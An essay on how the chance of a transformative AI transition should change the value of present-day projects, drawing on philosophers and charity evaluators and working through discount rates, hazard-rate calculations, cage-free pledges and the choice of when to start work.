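In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman asks whether people could find enough other things worth doing. He imagines an artist, Alice, carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will never discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will enjoy the sculpture just as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value it less. He acknowledges that reasonable people may disagree.

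He then argues that most people could replace whatever value they did lose. Most jobs already serve people who are alive, so the loss would be smaller than Scheffler suggests. The disaster would also create worthwhile work, such as therapy and helping people change careers. People could stop making sacrifices for their descendants, such as saving fuel. Above all, huge existing needs would remain, including those of more than a billion people in extreme poverty. Timmerman adds that if a cancer researcher left her post, someone similar would probably fill it, whereas a donor to a neglected charity can save children who would otherwise die.

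He does not think this means people should be cheerful. He describes a family who study art for years to prepare for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They spend their days cycling and visiting palaces instead, and have a better holiday than the one they planned, but they are still right to be sorry about the Louvre. Someone whose profession disappears may likewise end up with a better life and still have good reason to mourn the old one.

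Timmerman limits his claim to cases in which most people have many years left, the population is as large as now and society has not collapsed. A sudden AI catastrophe would break these conditions. Abundance would satisfy them, but it would weaken his argument by ending poverty, because his best replacement project is the fight against poverty. Machines might also be better than people at therapy and career advice. A person looking for useful work might find more of it in a dying world than in a world without want, though the world without want would be better for them in almost every other respect.

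His point about sacrifices does not apply here either. People who know that humanity will die out have no reason to save fuel for their great-grandchildren. But the charity's board gave catastrophe a 15% chance, which leaves an 85% chance that somebody will need what people save now.

### When the world changes and does not end

In Scheffler's cases, the cancer researcher fails because there is nobody left to cure. After an AI transition, there might be plenty of patients, but a machine might already have found an excellent cure. The lung biologist would then have what she wanted if she only ever wanted people to breathe easily, but she would have lost something if she wanted to be the one who helped them.

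John Danaher and Nyholm (2020) take this kind of loss seriously in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*. They argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation opens *achievement gaps* in the workplace, where something good happens but no person deserves the credit. These are the reverse of *responsibility gaps*, where a machine causes harm but no person can fairly be blamed. A radiographer who spends the day approving a machine's correct diagnoses helps produce a valuable result, but she may have done little she can be proud of.

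How much machines threaten an achievement depends on what the person is trying to do. Cars made running pointless for messengers, who aimed to deliver letters, but not for marathon runners, who aim to cover the distance on foot. Automation can also make new achievements possible, such as a small team designing a bridge that once needed a large firm. Even where the loss is real, it is a weak reason to hold machines back. It would be deeply wrong to let patients suffocate for two more years so that a human could discover the treatment.

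A transition may also remove the need a project serves, or increase it. Altshuler notes that an asteroid would make it pointless to save the African rhino, while human infertility could make saving it more urgent. AI transitions differ just as much. A food bank would have no work to do if AI brought abundance, but would be badly needed if AI caused mass unemployment.

Audiences can change without disappearing. A novelist may find in 2040 that readers still love stories but prefer the ones a machine writes for each of them. The people might change too, or machines might take their place. In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would restore our confidence in what we do. He considers the idea that nonhuman persons who shared our values might do as well as human successors, while humans who did not share them would be no help. He himself thinks that human survival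 matters in itself, and that the new species would be some consolation but not an equal replacement. A historian who writes for the future needs later readers who care about history, and humanity's survival alone does not guarantee them.

Altshuler's account of where projects come from is somewhat reassuring. He calls them adaptations to our mortality, because people have always chosen plans with a rough sense of how long they would live and what they could pass on. If immortals learned that they would die, they would have to abandon plans to watch every star burn out, but they could presumably make others. Similarly, people whose plans suit a world of forty-year careers might have to abandon them after an AI transition but be able to make new ones.

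Nick Bostrom is less sure that new plans would be easy to find. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. He points out that much of the leisure people expect to replace work has a practical purpose too. People exercise to be fit, but a drug might make them fitter. They study to know things, but a machine might one day put the knowledge straight into their brains. Human effort would then be unnecessary for nearly everything people now use it to get.

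Part of Bostrom's answer is that people could still enjoy themselves, do things for their own sake and adopt goals that only their own effort can meet. Someone who resolves to climb a mountain on foot cannot reach that goal by helicopter. Scheffler's discussion of games raises a doubt about this, because he suspects that games appeal to people partly as a relief from things that really matter, and they might pall if nothing else mattered. Bostrom also looks to ties between people, which seem more secure. If a daughter wants her father at her concert, no machine can attend in his place, and her wish gives him a reason to go that he did not have to invent.

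### Activities with and without an endpoint

In *Midlife* (2017), the philosopher Kieran Setiya offers another way to protect the value of what people do. He separates *telic* activities, which aim at an endpoint, from *atelic* ones, which do not. Walking home is telic because it is incomplete until you arrive and over once you do. Going for a stroll is atelic because you have already strolled after the first minute, and nothing is left unfinished when you stop.

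Setiya developed the idea for middle-aged people who succeed at one project after another but feel empty, because each success ends something that gave their life meaning. He advises them to care more about the atelic side of what they already do. A parent getting the children to bed is also spending time with them, and someone writing a book on ethics is also thinking about ethics.

The distinction also applies to the fear of interruption. If the transition cuts short a four-year biology degree after three years, the student will never complete it, but she will have studied biology for those three years, and nothing can undo that. C. S. Lewis told Oxford students in 1939 that learning was worth beginning even though war might prevent them from finishing.

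But that comfort is not enough when someone else needs the project finished. A surgeon may love operating, and every minute of it may be complete in Setiya's sense, but the patient still needs her to finish. Likewise, the lung biologist's enjoyment of doing science will not help patients breathe.

Many atelic activities also get their point from a goal. Looking for a cure has no built-in last moment, so a researcher could go on looking after a machine had found one, but her search would be as pointless as looking for keys she knew were in her pocket. And even if an activity is complete at every moment, losing later moments is still a loss. If a man who loves walking in the hills dies in a catastrophe at 35, he misses forty years of walks, even though nothing about his earlier walks was unfinished.

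### Four questions to ask of a project

Someone judging a project can ask when it pays off, what institutions it needs, whether it matters who does it, and whether doing it is good in itself. The first two questions are about whether the benefit will arrive, and the other two are about what would be left if a machine could deliver it. A project does not have to do well on all four, since easing a stranger's pain tonight is worthwhile even if it is tedious and anyone could do it. The answers may differ between catastrophe, abundance and mass loss of work, so it helps to consider each outcome separately.

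| Project | When does it pay off? | What does it need? | Does it matter who does it? | Is doing it good in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nursing shift | Within hours | A working ward tonight | Sometimes | Often |
| Research on a new drug | After ten years or more | Laboratories, trials, regulators, clinics | Hardly at all to patients | For some researchers |
| A doctoral thesis | Partly at once, partly after years | A university, and perhaps an academic job market | For the learning, yes | If the subject is well chosen |
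| Learning the cello | Within weeks, and more each year | An instrument and a teacher | Entirely | Yes |

A nurse who goes to work on Tuesday night will have eased people's pain by Wednesday morning. No forecast about 2030 changes that, and even Scheffler expects relief from pain to keep mattering in a world without a future. Training for three years to become a nurse is riskier, because its value depends on hospitals still employing people. But machines might take over only some of the work. A frightened patient may want to hold a human hand, while another would rather have a robot wash him because it is less embarrassing.

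Drug research does badly on the first three questions. A drug that arrives after catastrophe or abundance will probably help nobody, as the earlier calculation assumed. After mass loss of work, people would still fall ill, but machines that could do almost every paid job could presumably do this research too. The research still has value now, because the board in the earlier example gave a 55% chance to outcomes in which most people go on living by working. The size of the discount for the drug has to be calculated. The biologist could look for parts of the field that produce results sooner, such as testing whether an existing medicine helps patients with lung disease. Her love of the laboratory gives her a personal reason to stay, but a charity that funds her to cure people cannot give that reason much weight.

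Whether a doctoral thesis would keep its point depends on why the student is writing it. Suppose three students are studying the causes of a medieval famine. One wants to become a professor, which will be possible only if universities are hiring historians in six years. Another wants the world to know what caused the famine, so he might be pleased, or at least not feel cheated, if a machine worked it out next spring. The third wants to understand the famine for herself. She could read the machine's explanation, but she would still have to think it through, unless the technology Bostrom describes for putting knowledge into brains already existed. Her reason is the least likely of the three to be undermined by AI, although she still needs enough money to live on while she studies.

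Someone who takes up the cello at 40 does it because she wants to play. She can already listen to recordings by players far better than she will ever be, so she would lose nothing if a machine outplayed them all. She enjoys her first tunes within weeks. A catastrophe would take away her later years of playing, and if she lost her job she might be unable to afford lessons. Those losses would be much worse for someone whose whole life is music, an example of what Williams called a ground project. A young cellist who practises six hours a day to win a place in an orchestra needs audiences who will pay to hear people play, as well as an instrument and a teacher. If audiences stop paying, she will lose the career she was practising for, while the amateur can carry on as before.

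## Discounting a project's later benefits

A lung drug that first reaches patients in 2040 may count for less than the same drug today because it comes later, because the patients will be richer by then, or because the AI transition may come first. People often combine these reasons into a single discount rate. It is better to keep them separate, because they apply to different kinds of benefit and justify discounts of very different sizes.

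### Does lateness itself matter?

In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments in comparison with earlier ones, and he blamed the practice on weak imagination. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit made the best-known modern case against it in 1992. They argued that a person's pain matters no less because they live in another century, just as it matters no less because they live a thousand miles away. Even a modest discount rate compounds over long periods, so at 5% a year, one death today outweighs a billion deaths 425 years from now.

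Cowen and Parfit accepted that later benefits are often less certain, or go to people who need them less. They wanted decision-makers to account for those facts directly, since neither uncertainty nor wealth necessarily grows at a steady yearly rate.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023) write in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that most philosophers agree wellbeing doesn't count for less simply because it is later, though Heath and Russell have argued otherwise. Mogensen explores a case for a small discount based on partiality. If parents may favour their own children over strangers, perhaps people may also favour the generations closest to them. But this does little to justify discounting benefits to a lung patient in 2040, who is probably alive already.

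Economists also worry that if thousands of later generations all count equally, a small permanent gain to each of them could oblige people today to live in poverty and save the rest of their income. Parfit replied that this shows there is a limit to what any generation must give up, not that later people matter less. He seems to be right, because a discount rate would give less weight even to later people we could help without giving anything up.

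People behave as if they prefer benefits sooner, but that is weak evidence about what they should do. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023) judged estimates of people's time preferences extremely noisy and implausibly high. It also reports that experts in a large survey most often chose a rate of zero, although few organisations use zero in practice. GiveWell, which estimates how much good health charities do with each dollar, is one of the few that do. GiveWell (2020) reasons that people open savings accounts partly to commit themselves to saving, which suggests that their preference for spending now is often involuntary.

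The dispute over pure time preference hardly matters for the lung biologist's project, though it matters a great deal to anyone planning for the year 3000. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit 14 years away still counts for 87% of its full value. By contrast, a 10% annual hazard rate for an AI transition leaves only a 23% chance of reaching that year without one.

### Richer beneficiaries

An extra £100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If the people a project helps are going to be richer, a later gift of money will therefore do less good. Ramsey's formula, a version of which appeared in the argument about interest rates, adds this effect to pure time preference:

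*r* = *ρ* + *θg*.

Here *r* is the yearly rate at which to discount later income, *ρ* is pure time preference, *g* is growth in the recipients' consumption, and *θ* is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if *θ* is 1, and a quarter as much if *θ* is 2. With *ρ* at zero, *θ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 2%. Consumption then doubles in 35 years, when an extra pound is worth half as much as it is now.

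The relevant growth rate, *g*, is that of the beneficiaries' own consumption. AI could bring average growth of 20% a year while the consumption of a cleaner who has lost her job falls by 3% a year. For her *g* is −3%, so with *θ* at 1 and no pure time preference, a pound given to her later counts for more than a pound given now. Anyone who uses forecasts of AI-driven growth in the formula therefore has to consider who will receive that growth.

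Wealth also affects the value of money much more than the value of health, since a day of breathlessness is about as bad for a millionaire as for anyone else. Rethink Priorities found that most organisations discount health and money at the same rate, but it was not convinced by their arguments and recommended a lower rate for health, with low to medium confidence. The carry-over share already allows for the chance that abundance makes the lung drug redundant, so raising *g* for the same reason would discount the drug twice.

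GiveWell's own rate shows how much such details matter. It discounts later gains in income by 4% a year: 1.7% for growing wealth, 0.9% for benefits that build on themselves, such as better nutrition, and 1.4% for the chance that some upheaval prevents the gains. GiveWell assumes 3% growth and sets *θ* at 1.59, which in Ramsey's formula would give nearly 5% for wealth alone, rather than 1.7%.

GiveWell's figure is lower because it treats gains as percentages of income. A treatment that raises earnings by 10% is worth $100 a year to someone earning $1,000 and $200 to someone earning $2,000. If *θ* is 1, those two gains are equally good, and growth is no reason to discount. Only the part of *θ* above 1 adds to the discount rate. Here that part is 0.59, which multiplied by 3% growth gives about 1.8%, close to GiveWell's figure.

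Sanjay Joshi, who reviewed the rate for SoGive, another charity analysis group, calls GiveWell's method clear and simple but non-standard. Rethink Priorities sees it as a variant of Ramsey's formula and recommended raising the rate from 4% to 4.3%, mainly because it expected faster growth. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) supported that change while noting enormous uncertainty about the inputs. Rethink Priorities also noted that GiveWell sets *θ* at 1 elsewhere in its calculations. Using 1 throughout would lower the rate to 2.3%, a far bigger change than the recommended increase.

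### The chance that the transition comes first

For most present projects, the risk of a transition matters more than either lateness or wealth. The expected benefit in any one year is

*b* × [*S* + (1 − *S*)*k*].

Here *b* is the benefit the project would bring that year if there were no transition, *S* is the chance that the transition has not come by then, and *k* is the carry-over share. The project delivers its full benefit with probability *S* and only the fraction *k* of it with probability 1 − *S*. The project's value is the sum of these expected benefits over all years.

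The earlier calculation for the lung drug used *S* = 0.4 and *k* = 0, which cut 2,000 patients to 800. If a quarter of the benefit survived the transition, the expected number would be

2,000 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 1,100 patients.

Two invented projects have the same cost. Project A is a clinic that helps 100 people a year for 20 years. Project B is a research programme that helps nobody for the first ten years and then 400 people a year for the next ten. Without any transition, A would help 2,000 people and B would help 4,000.

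At a constant hazard rate of 10%, *S* is 0.9 after one year, 0.35 after ten and 0.12 after twenty. With no carry-over, the clinic's expected benefit falls from 90 people in its first year to 12 in its last, for a total of about 791. The research programme produces no benefit in the early years, when *S* is high, but its larger payoff brings its total to 818, nearly the same as the clinic's. With a carry-over share of 0.25, the totals rise to 1,093 for the clinic and 1,613 for the research programme. The table also gives results for lower and higher hazard rates.

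| Hazard rate | Carry-over share | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1,219 | 1,826 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 1,414 | 2,369 |
| 10% | 0 | 791 | 818 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 1,093 | 1,613 |
| 20% | 0 | 395 | 153 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 797 | 1,115 |

The date of the transition affects how much good each project does, but the carry-over share matters more for the choice between them. If nothing survives, B is better at hazard rates below about 10.4% and A is better above that, so the decision depends on a forecast that experts cannot agree on. But if each project keeps more than about 11% of its benefit, B is better at every constant hazard rate. Someone choosing between these projects would therefore do better to think about what would survive than to read another timeline forecast.

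Both projects had the same carry-over share in that comparison, but real projects rarely do. After most people lost their jobs, they might still visit a clinic, while machines did the research. If the clinic keeps a quarter of its benefit and the research keeps none, the clinic's discounted benefit at a 10% hazard rate is 1,093, compared with 818 for the research.

The share is also an average over different kinds of transition. The charity's board gave 10% to abundance, 20% to mass loss of work and 15% to catastrophe. Suppose that a project would keep a tenth of its benefit in abundance, half after mass loss of work and none after a catastrophe. Its carry-over share is then

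(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.24.

For a food bank the figure could even exceed 1, because mass unemployment would increase the need for it.

Costs may stop at the transition too. If the clinic costs £100,000 a year and would close when the transition came, its expected cost over twenty years at a 10% hazard rate is about £791,000, compared with the £2 million in its budget. A research programme that spends all its money at the start would save nothing. Comparing benefits alone would therefore overrate projects that spend their money early and produce their benefits late.

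### Why averaging the rates goes wrong

Someone who cannot decide between a hazard rate of 2% and one of 20% may be tempted to use 11%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 why this goes wrong over long periods. What needs averaging is the chance of reaching each year, and after 20 years the results are very different:

- at 2%: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%
- at 20%: 0.80²⁰ ≈ 1%
- even odds of each: (67% + 1%) ÷ 2 = 34%
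- at 11%: 0.89²⁰ ≈ 10%.

After twenty years, the 20% rate has already brought the chance close to zero and can hardly reduce it further. Nearly all the remaining chance comes from the possibility that the lower rate was right. As with the averaged forecasts earlier, the combined rate falls while no transition comes, from 11% in the first year to about 2.3% after twenty years.

This can reverse a decision. With no carry-over and a flat 11%, the clinic is worth 730 and the research programme 694. With even odds of 2% and 20%, the clinic is worth 1,012 and the research programme 1,541. Both calculations start from the same forecasts, but only the second uses them correctly.

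Oscar Delaney's *GiveWell misuses discount rates* applies the point to charities that treat children for intestinal worms. The estimated benefits of treatment include higher incomes many years later. Replacing GiveWell's single 4% rate with a spread of rates, such as even odds of 2% and 6%, could raise the estimated value of those charities by 10% or more. Delaney calls his numbers "very dodgy", and his main argument is for a better method.

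A project that does well in this calculation still relies on change being slow, and the reason it is slow matters. A research programme can probably continue if AI stalls because engineers run into technical limits, but it has probably failed too if AI stalls because a nuclear war has wrecked the laboratories that make the chips. The benefit *b* should therefore be estimated for worlds in which no transition has happened, including the bad ones.

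### Cage-free eggs after the transition

Animal charities have had to face these questions because many of their campaigns win promises that take effect years later. A company might promise in 2018 to stop buying eggs from caged hens by 2025, and hens benefit for as long as it keeps its word.

The charity Anima International asked for advice on how transformative AI should affect animal welfare work. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) responded with *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, based on two or three days' research. They expect little in the world to be the same by about 2035. McDonald's may not exist, farmers may no longer keep hens, and a company without human workers might not honour a promise made before the transition. They advise campaigners to count benefits up to the transition and treat most later ones as roughly zero, unless there is a specific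 reason to expect them to last.

They also doubt that anyone can tell whether attempts to shape a transformed world would help or harm. West gives the example of a declaration that every being has a right not to have its genetic structure modified in harmful ways. Though it sounds friendly to animals, he thinks it could stop people from modifying farm animals to feel less pain. This is a good reason to be cautious about writing today's ideas into permanent rules, but a weaker one for setting the later value of a cage-free pledge at zero, since it is hard to see how keeping the pledge would hurt hens as often as it helped them.

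Vaintrob and West applied their view to Saulius Šimčikas's *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, which estimated how long company pledges would stay relevant. Šimčikas already expected pledges to fade for ordinary reasons, such as companies merging, forgetting old promises or returning to cheaper farming in a crisis. Vaintrob and West's alternative curve cuts the median life of a pledge from 37 years to 9. If both curves fell at a constant rate, the change would remove about three-quarters of a pledge's total benefit.

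Vaintrob and West describe the alternative as a simple model with a 10% risk each year, but their figures do not quite fit it. At a constant 10%, a pledge has even odds of lasting 6.6 years, and adding the ordinary fading in Šimčikas's curve would shorten that to about 5.6. Their median of 9 years corresponds to a constant 7.4%, or to a 10% yearly risk that begins between two and three years from now. The later start would be reasonable, since few people expect the transition next year. Vaintrob and West call the schedule oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it.

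A figure near 9 years is not extreme, even without AI. Šimčikas calculated that other evaluators' estimates for cage-free campaigns implied 14.3 years of impact in Turkey and 8.8 in the Middle East. He thought both were too low and would have put Turkey's at perhaps 40 years. Experienced evaluators can disagree by a factor of about three without considering AI.

Lewis Bollard, a grantmaker in animal welfare, questioned whether a project's later benefits should be discounted to zero. He imagined six versions of 2050. In the first, no physical humans remain. In the second, people eat quite different food, and in the third, they eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's. In the fourth, McDonald's survives radical change and has no obvious reason to drop its pledge. In the fifth, AI turns out to be more like the internet, and in the sixth, AGI never arrives. The pledge would be worthless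 in the first three versions but would still matter in the last three, and Bollard did not think the first three were obviously more likely.

His list fits the formula neatly. If all six versions are equally likely, the chance of no transition by 2050 is a third, and the pledge survives one of the four kinds of transition. The fraction of its benefit that remains in that year is

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

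West replied that Bollard's normal-looking futures are stranger than they seem. Companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon pledges, and they would have a better one if machines replaced all their workers. Michael Dickens, another commenter, gave an 80% probability to the first two versions and 15% to no AGI, which would leave the pledge with little more than 15% of its benefit. Michael St Jules answered that most people alive after a transition would be the same people with the same tastes.

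St Jules also saw a problem for Bollard's side. If people become very rich, they may pay for cage-free eggs without any pledge. The pledge would then still be in force but make no difference to hens. A carry-over share should therefore measure the difference a project makes, not just whether its pledge lasts.

Vasco Grilo preferred to keep a discount rate of 3% a year, citing a forecast of 20 years until AI can do all remote work. A 50% chance of that happening within 20 years is equivalent to a 3.4% chance each year, so his rate is roughly right for someone who accepts the forecast and thinks none of a project's benefits would continue afterwards. The rate doesn't also account for the ordinary reasons pledges fade, unless enough of the benefits would continue to offset them.

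Some animal advocates nevertheless defend slow projects whose benefits are large enough. If a quick campaign is certain to succeed and a slow one has a 20% chance of succeeding in time, the slow one has the higher expected value if its benefit is more than five times as large. At a 10% chance, its benefit must be more than ten times as large. Both thresholds are lower if the quick campaign might also fail. Vaintrob and West suggest a very simple rule of ignoring any benefit more than ten years away. That rule would give the research programme in the earlier example a value of zero, although at a 10% hazard rate the programme is worth slightly more than the clinic.

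A project's later payoff has to be large enough to make up for ordinary risks as well as the risk from AI. Research into the welfare of wild animals may need 15 years of steady funding, stable politics, sympathetic officials and continued human influence over wild places. If each of these four conditions has a 97% chance of lasting another year, the chance that all four last 15 years is 16%. Adding a 10% annual hazard rate for the AI transition lowers that to 3%. A donor who rejects such a project because of AI might have had enough reason to reject it anyway.

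Some donors may also turn down slow projects because they dislike the risk of making no difference. A 5% chance of helping 10,000 animals has the same expected value as a certainty of helping 500, but many people prefer the certainty. That preference is an attitude to risk, and donors who have it should say so instead of raising the discount rate until the slow project looks worse than the alternative.

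### What a discount on projects leaves out

A dispute about GiveWell raised the question of whether the same reasoning applies to saving lives. In October 2022, Delaney's *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that the 1.4% a year GiveWell allowed for the risk of upheaval was too low. One researcher's forecast of a 50% chance of TAI (transformative AI) by 2040 implied 3.8% a year for TAI alone, and a survey of 738 experts, whose median forecast was 2059, implied 1.9%. Raising GiveWell's total discount rate from 4% to 5% would reduce the value of the deworming charities by 19%, and raising it to 7% would reduce it by about 45%.

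The case has become stronger since then. Even the most cautious of the AGI forecasts converted into yearly rates earlier came to 2%. In 2023, Rethink Priorities judged GiveWell's 1.4% roughly in line with other organisations' figures, which ranged from 0.1% to 2.3%. But those other figures were estimates of existential risk. GiveWell's category is also meant to include major changes in economic structure, so its rate ought to be higher.

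Replying to Delaney below the post, St Jules agreed that if TAI makes poor people richer, an extra 10% on a worker's wages in 2045 will matter less. But he pointed out that the poorest countries might not feel much effect for years after TAI arrives. He also thought the argument failed for charities that save lives, whose later benefits he would discount only for the risk of extinction or a global catastrophe. Delaney agreed that the delay weakened his conclusion, and found the point about saving lives interesting.

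St Jules is right about lives, as an example shows. Suppose that a donor pays for malaria treatment that saves a five-year-old girl in 2026. It gives her 60 more years in a world like today's, 10 if a catastrophe kills everyone in 2036, and perhaps 200 if AI leads to medicine that greatly extends life. Taking the board's 15% for catastrophe and 10% for abundance, and supposing that abundance brings the longer life, the expected gain is

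0.15 × 10 + 0.75 × 60 + 0.10 × 200 = 66.5 years.

That is more than the 60 years she would expect without AI. Someone who finds the 200 years too speculative can replace them with another 60, which gives an expected 52.5 years. Even with a 70% chance of catastrophe and no weight given to longer lives, the treatment should bring her an expected 25 years.

Suppose the donor treats the girl's life like the lung drug, with a 10% hazard rate and no carry-over. Her sixty years then count as only nine. Zero is the wrong carry-over share because, although a machine can replace a drug, a charity or a pledge, the girl will still be alive after any transition that is not a catastrophe. The board's figures put the chance of a catastrophic transition at one in three, so her carry-over share is about two-thirds. With the same 10% hazard rate, the formula then gives 43 years, before counting any chance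 of a longer life.

Her later years might be worse than they would have been, for instance if she lost her livelihood and nobody supported her. A donor may take that into account, as they would a famine or a war, because it affects how well her life goes. But those years would not be worth less merely because they came after the transition.

A small chance of a very long life can make up most of the expected gain. A 1% chance that the girl lives for 10,000 years adds 100 years, more than all the ordinary possibilities put together, and nobody has good evidence for the 1%. It is safer to give the result with and without such cases, so the donor knows whether a decision depends on them.

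The prospect of a transition also narrows the gap between saving the young and saving the old. Without AI, saving the girl might give her 60 more years of life, and saving a man of 65 might give him 20. If a catastrophe comes in 2036, each gains at most 10 years. If life-extending medicine arrives that year, both could gain far more, provided the man is still alive to receive it.

An abundant future can make up for only some losses. If a lung drug is never developed and AI brings a cure in 2036, the patients who would have needed the drug in 2040 will be well, but no later cure can help a girl who dies in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) mentions the prospect of a much richer world with less need for global health funding as a secondary reason for spending faster. That prospect is a reason to expect later gifts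 to achieve less, but it does not imply that the people who might have received them matter less.

Parfit gave an example that separates these two thoughts. Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a century later a child treads on it. The child's injury is as bad as it would have been on the day the glass fell. But if someone may clear the wood before then, an injury is less likely. In the same way, the lung biologist may reasonably treat a drug for 2040 as worth less than a quarter of an equally good one today. But if she learned that a patient would certainly need the drug in 2040, and that nothing else would help him, she would have no reason to discount his illness.

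## Choosing whether to act now or wait

The chance that AI transforms the world before help arrives is a reason to help people soon. AI also gives people a reason to delay, because the tools for many kinds of work are improving fast and someone who starts later may finish earlier. A historian with six years of archive work ahead of her might wonder whether she could do it in three if she waited until 2028.

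### The wait calculation

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story *Far Centaurus*, travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri, only to find that people who left later in faster ships have already settled there. Andrew Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, examined the choice such travellers face. If every crew expects a faster ship to overtake it, no crew has much reason to leave, and Kennedy calls this an *incentive trap*. His way out is to add the years of waiting to the years of travel and look for the smallest total:

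*T* = *w* + *N* ÷ *s*.

Here *T* is the time from now until the finish, *w* is the wait, *N* is how long the task would take with today's tools, and *s* is how many times faster the tools are by the end of the wait. Each extra year of waiting shortens the work by less than the year before did, so at some point further delay only postpones the finish. Kennedy's example was a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away, with speeds growing by 1.4% a year. Heller (2017) reports in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* that the earliest arrival in this example was 712 years after 2006.

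Suppose the historian's task would take six years with today's tools, tools double in speed every two years, and she must keep the tools she starts with.

| Start after (years) | Work takes (years) | Finish after (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

She finishes earliest if she waits about 2.1 years, when another month of waiting would shorten the work by exactly a month. She then finishes at 5.0 years, a year ahead of a colleague who began at once. Heller also derives that waiting never leads to an earlier finish for tasks shorter than about 1.44 times the doubling time. In her case that threshold is 2.9 years, so she should begin any shorter task today.

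Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona had already applied the idea to computers in a 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. Computing power was then doubling every 18 months, and they calculated that any computation needing less than 26 months should start immediately. Someone with a 41-month computation could take a year off, buy a new machine and still finish three months sooner than by starting at once.

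All this depends on tools improving as expected. If their speed doubled only every four years, the historian who waited 2.1 years would finish in 6.3 years, counting the wait, and if it stopped improving she would finish in 8.1. Kennedy thought it irrational to stay at home for fear that later technology would make the journey redundant, partly because growth rates can change in ways that favor leaving early.

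### Where the argument for waiting fails

The historian example assumes that she must keep the tools she started with. *Simulations* (2012), which runs the same calculation for rival research groups, calls that assumption somewhat unrealistic even for computers, and it is less realistic still for AI software that anyone can update overnight. If she starts now and changes tools once, after two years, she will have done two years' worth of the work and can do the remaining four years' worth in two, finishing at 4.0 years. If she upgrades continuously, she finishes at about 3.2 years, and starting later cannot make her finish sooner. Waiting for better tools makes sense only when changing them midway is difficult or expensive, as it would be for a hospital that builds its wards around one kind of scanner.

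The calculation is also based only on the date when the whole task ends. Suppose the task is to treat 6,000 patients for a painful condition, at 1,000 a year with today's equipment. If the clinic opens now, the average patient waits three years. If it opens after 2.1 years, it treats the last patient a year sooner, but the average patient waits nearly 3.6 years, which adds more than 3,000 years of pain in total. A delay of about six weeks gives the shortest average wait, but it is barely shorter than with no delay. By contrast, a new drug helps nobody until it is ready, so the earliest finish is also best for patients.

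Waiting also doesn't help when the speed comes from practice. A trainee surgeon may double her speed every two years, but only because she operates every week, and if she takes 2.1 years off, she will finish 2.1 years later. Similarly, if every historian waited for software that reads medieval handwriting, nobody would correct its mistakes, and it might not improve much.

### Ord on early and late work

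Unlike the historian, people working against large dangers often don't know what their task is. The philosopher Toby Ord started from this problem in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. (Existential risks are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Ord compared our view of the future to nearsightedness. A researcher might spend ten years on AI safety and then learn that some other danger was greater, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

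Other work is worth more if people do it early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should turn as soon as possible. Education and recruiting bring benefits over all the years that follow, and Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Money and political influence are also worth gathering early, because people can use them on whatever turns out to matter. He added, less confidently, that research with many stages needs an early start because, like the storeys of a skyscraper, the stages have to be completed in order.

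On this advice, the lung biologist might start collecting patient samples now, since any later method could use them, and put off designing molecules by hand.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in reply to the essay that doing concrete research teaches things that theorising cannot, and that a movement which only talks about research will attract people who like to talk about it. The reader also warned that movements disband and people lose interest, so it can be good to use resources while they are available. Ord had already allowed for some early research, provided its purpose was to find out where to go next or to win support.

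His advice also assumed plenty of time, because he relied on a survey that gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Suppose a two-year course would double what a student achieves in each later year. If the transition were 25 years away, the course would raise her total from 25 years' worth of work to 46, but if it were three years away, the course would cut her total from three to two.

However, she doesn't know the date. If the hazard rate is constant, her prospects after two years without a transition are the same as they were at the start, except that she now works twice as well. So the course is worth taking if the chance of getting through those two years without a transition is better than even, which is true at any hazard rate below about 29% a year. Of the forecasts converted earlier, only the one by Lifland and colleagues gives a higher rate, which would make the course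 a mistake.

Ord has since reached a similar view about planning in general. He argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world. *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years and reports that he advises hedging against an early arrival while also using the opportunities a late one would allow.

A contributor to the discussion of *Which questions can't we punt?* argues against dropping every question that AI could soon answer. A 50% chance that AI will later do most of the work on a topic halves the value of working on it now, and a 90% chance cuts it to a tenth. But a person's best project in one field is often more than twice as valuable as their best project in another, so they may be right to stay where they are. This argument seems sound for a historian who knows a rare language, but it is less helpful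 to someone whose skills are common and whose topic machines already handle well.

### Giving now or saving to give

Money holds its value better than skill does, and donors can usually earn a return while they wait. ScienceMon, the lung biologist, still wanted to give soon because savings would be useless after either catastrophe or abundance. That reasoning is decisive only if there is almost no chance of any other outcome.

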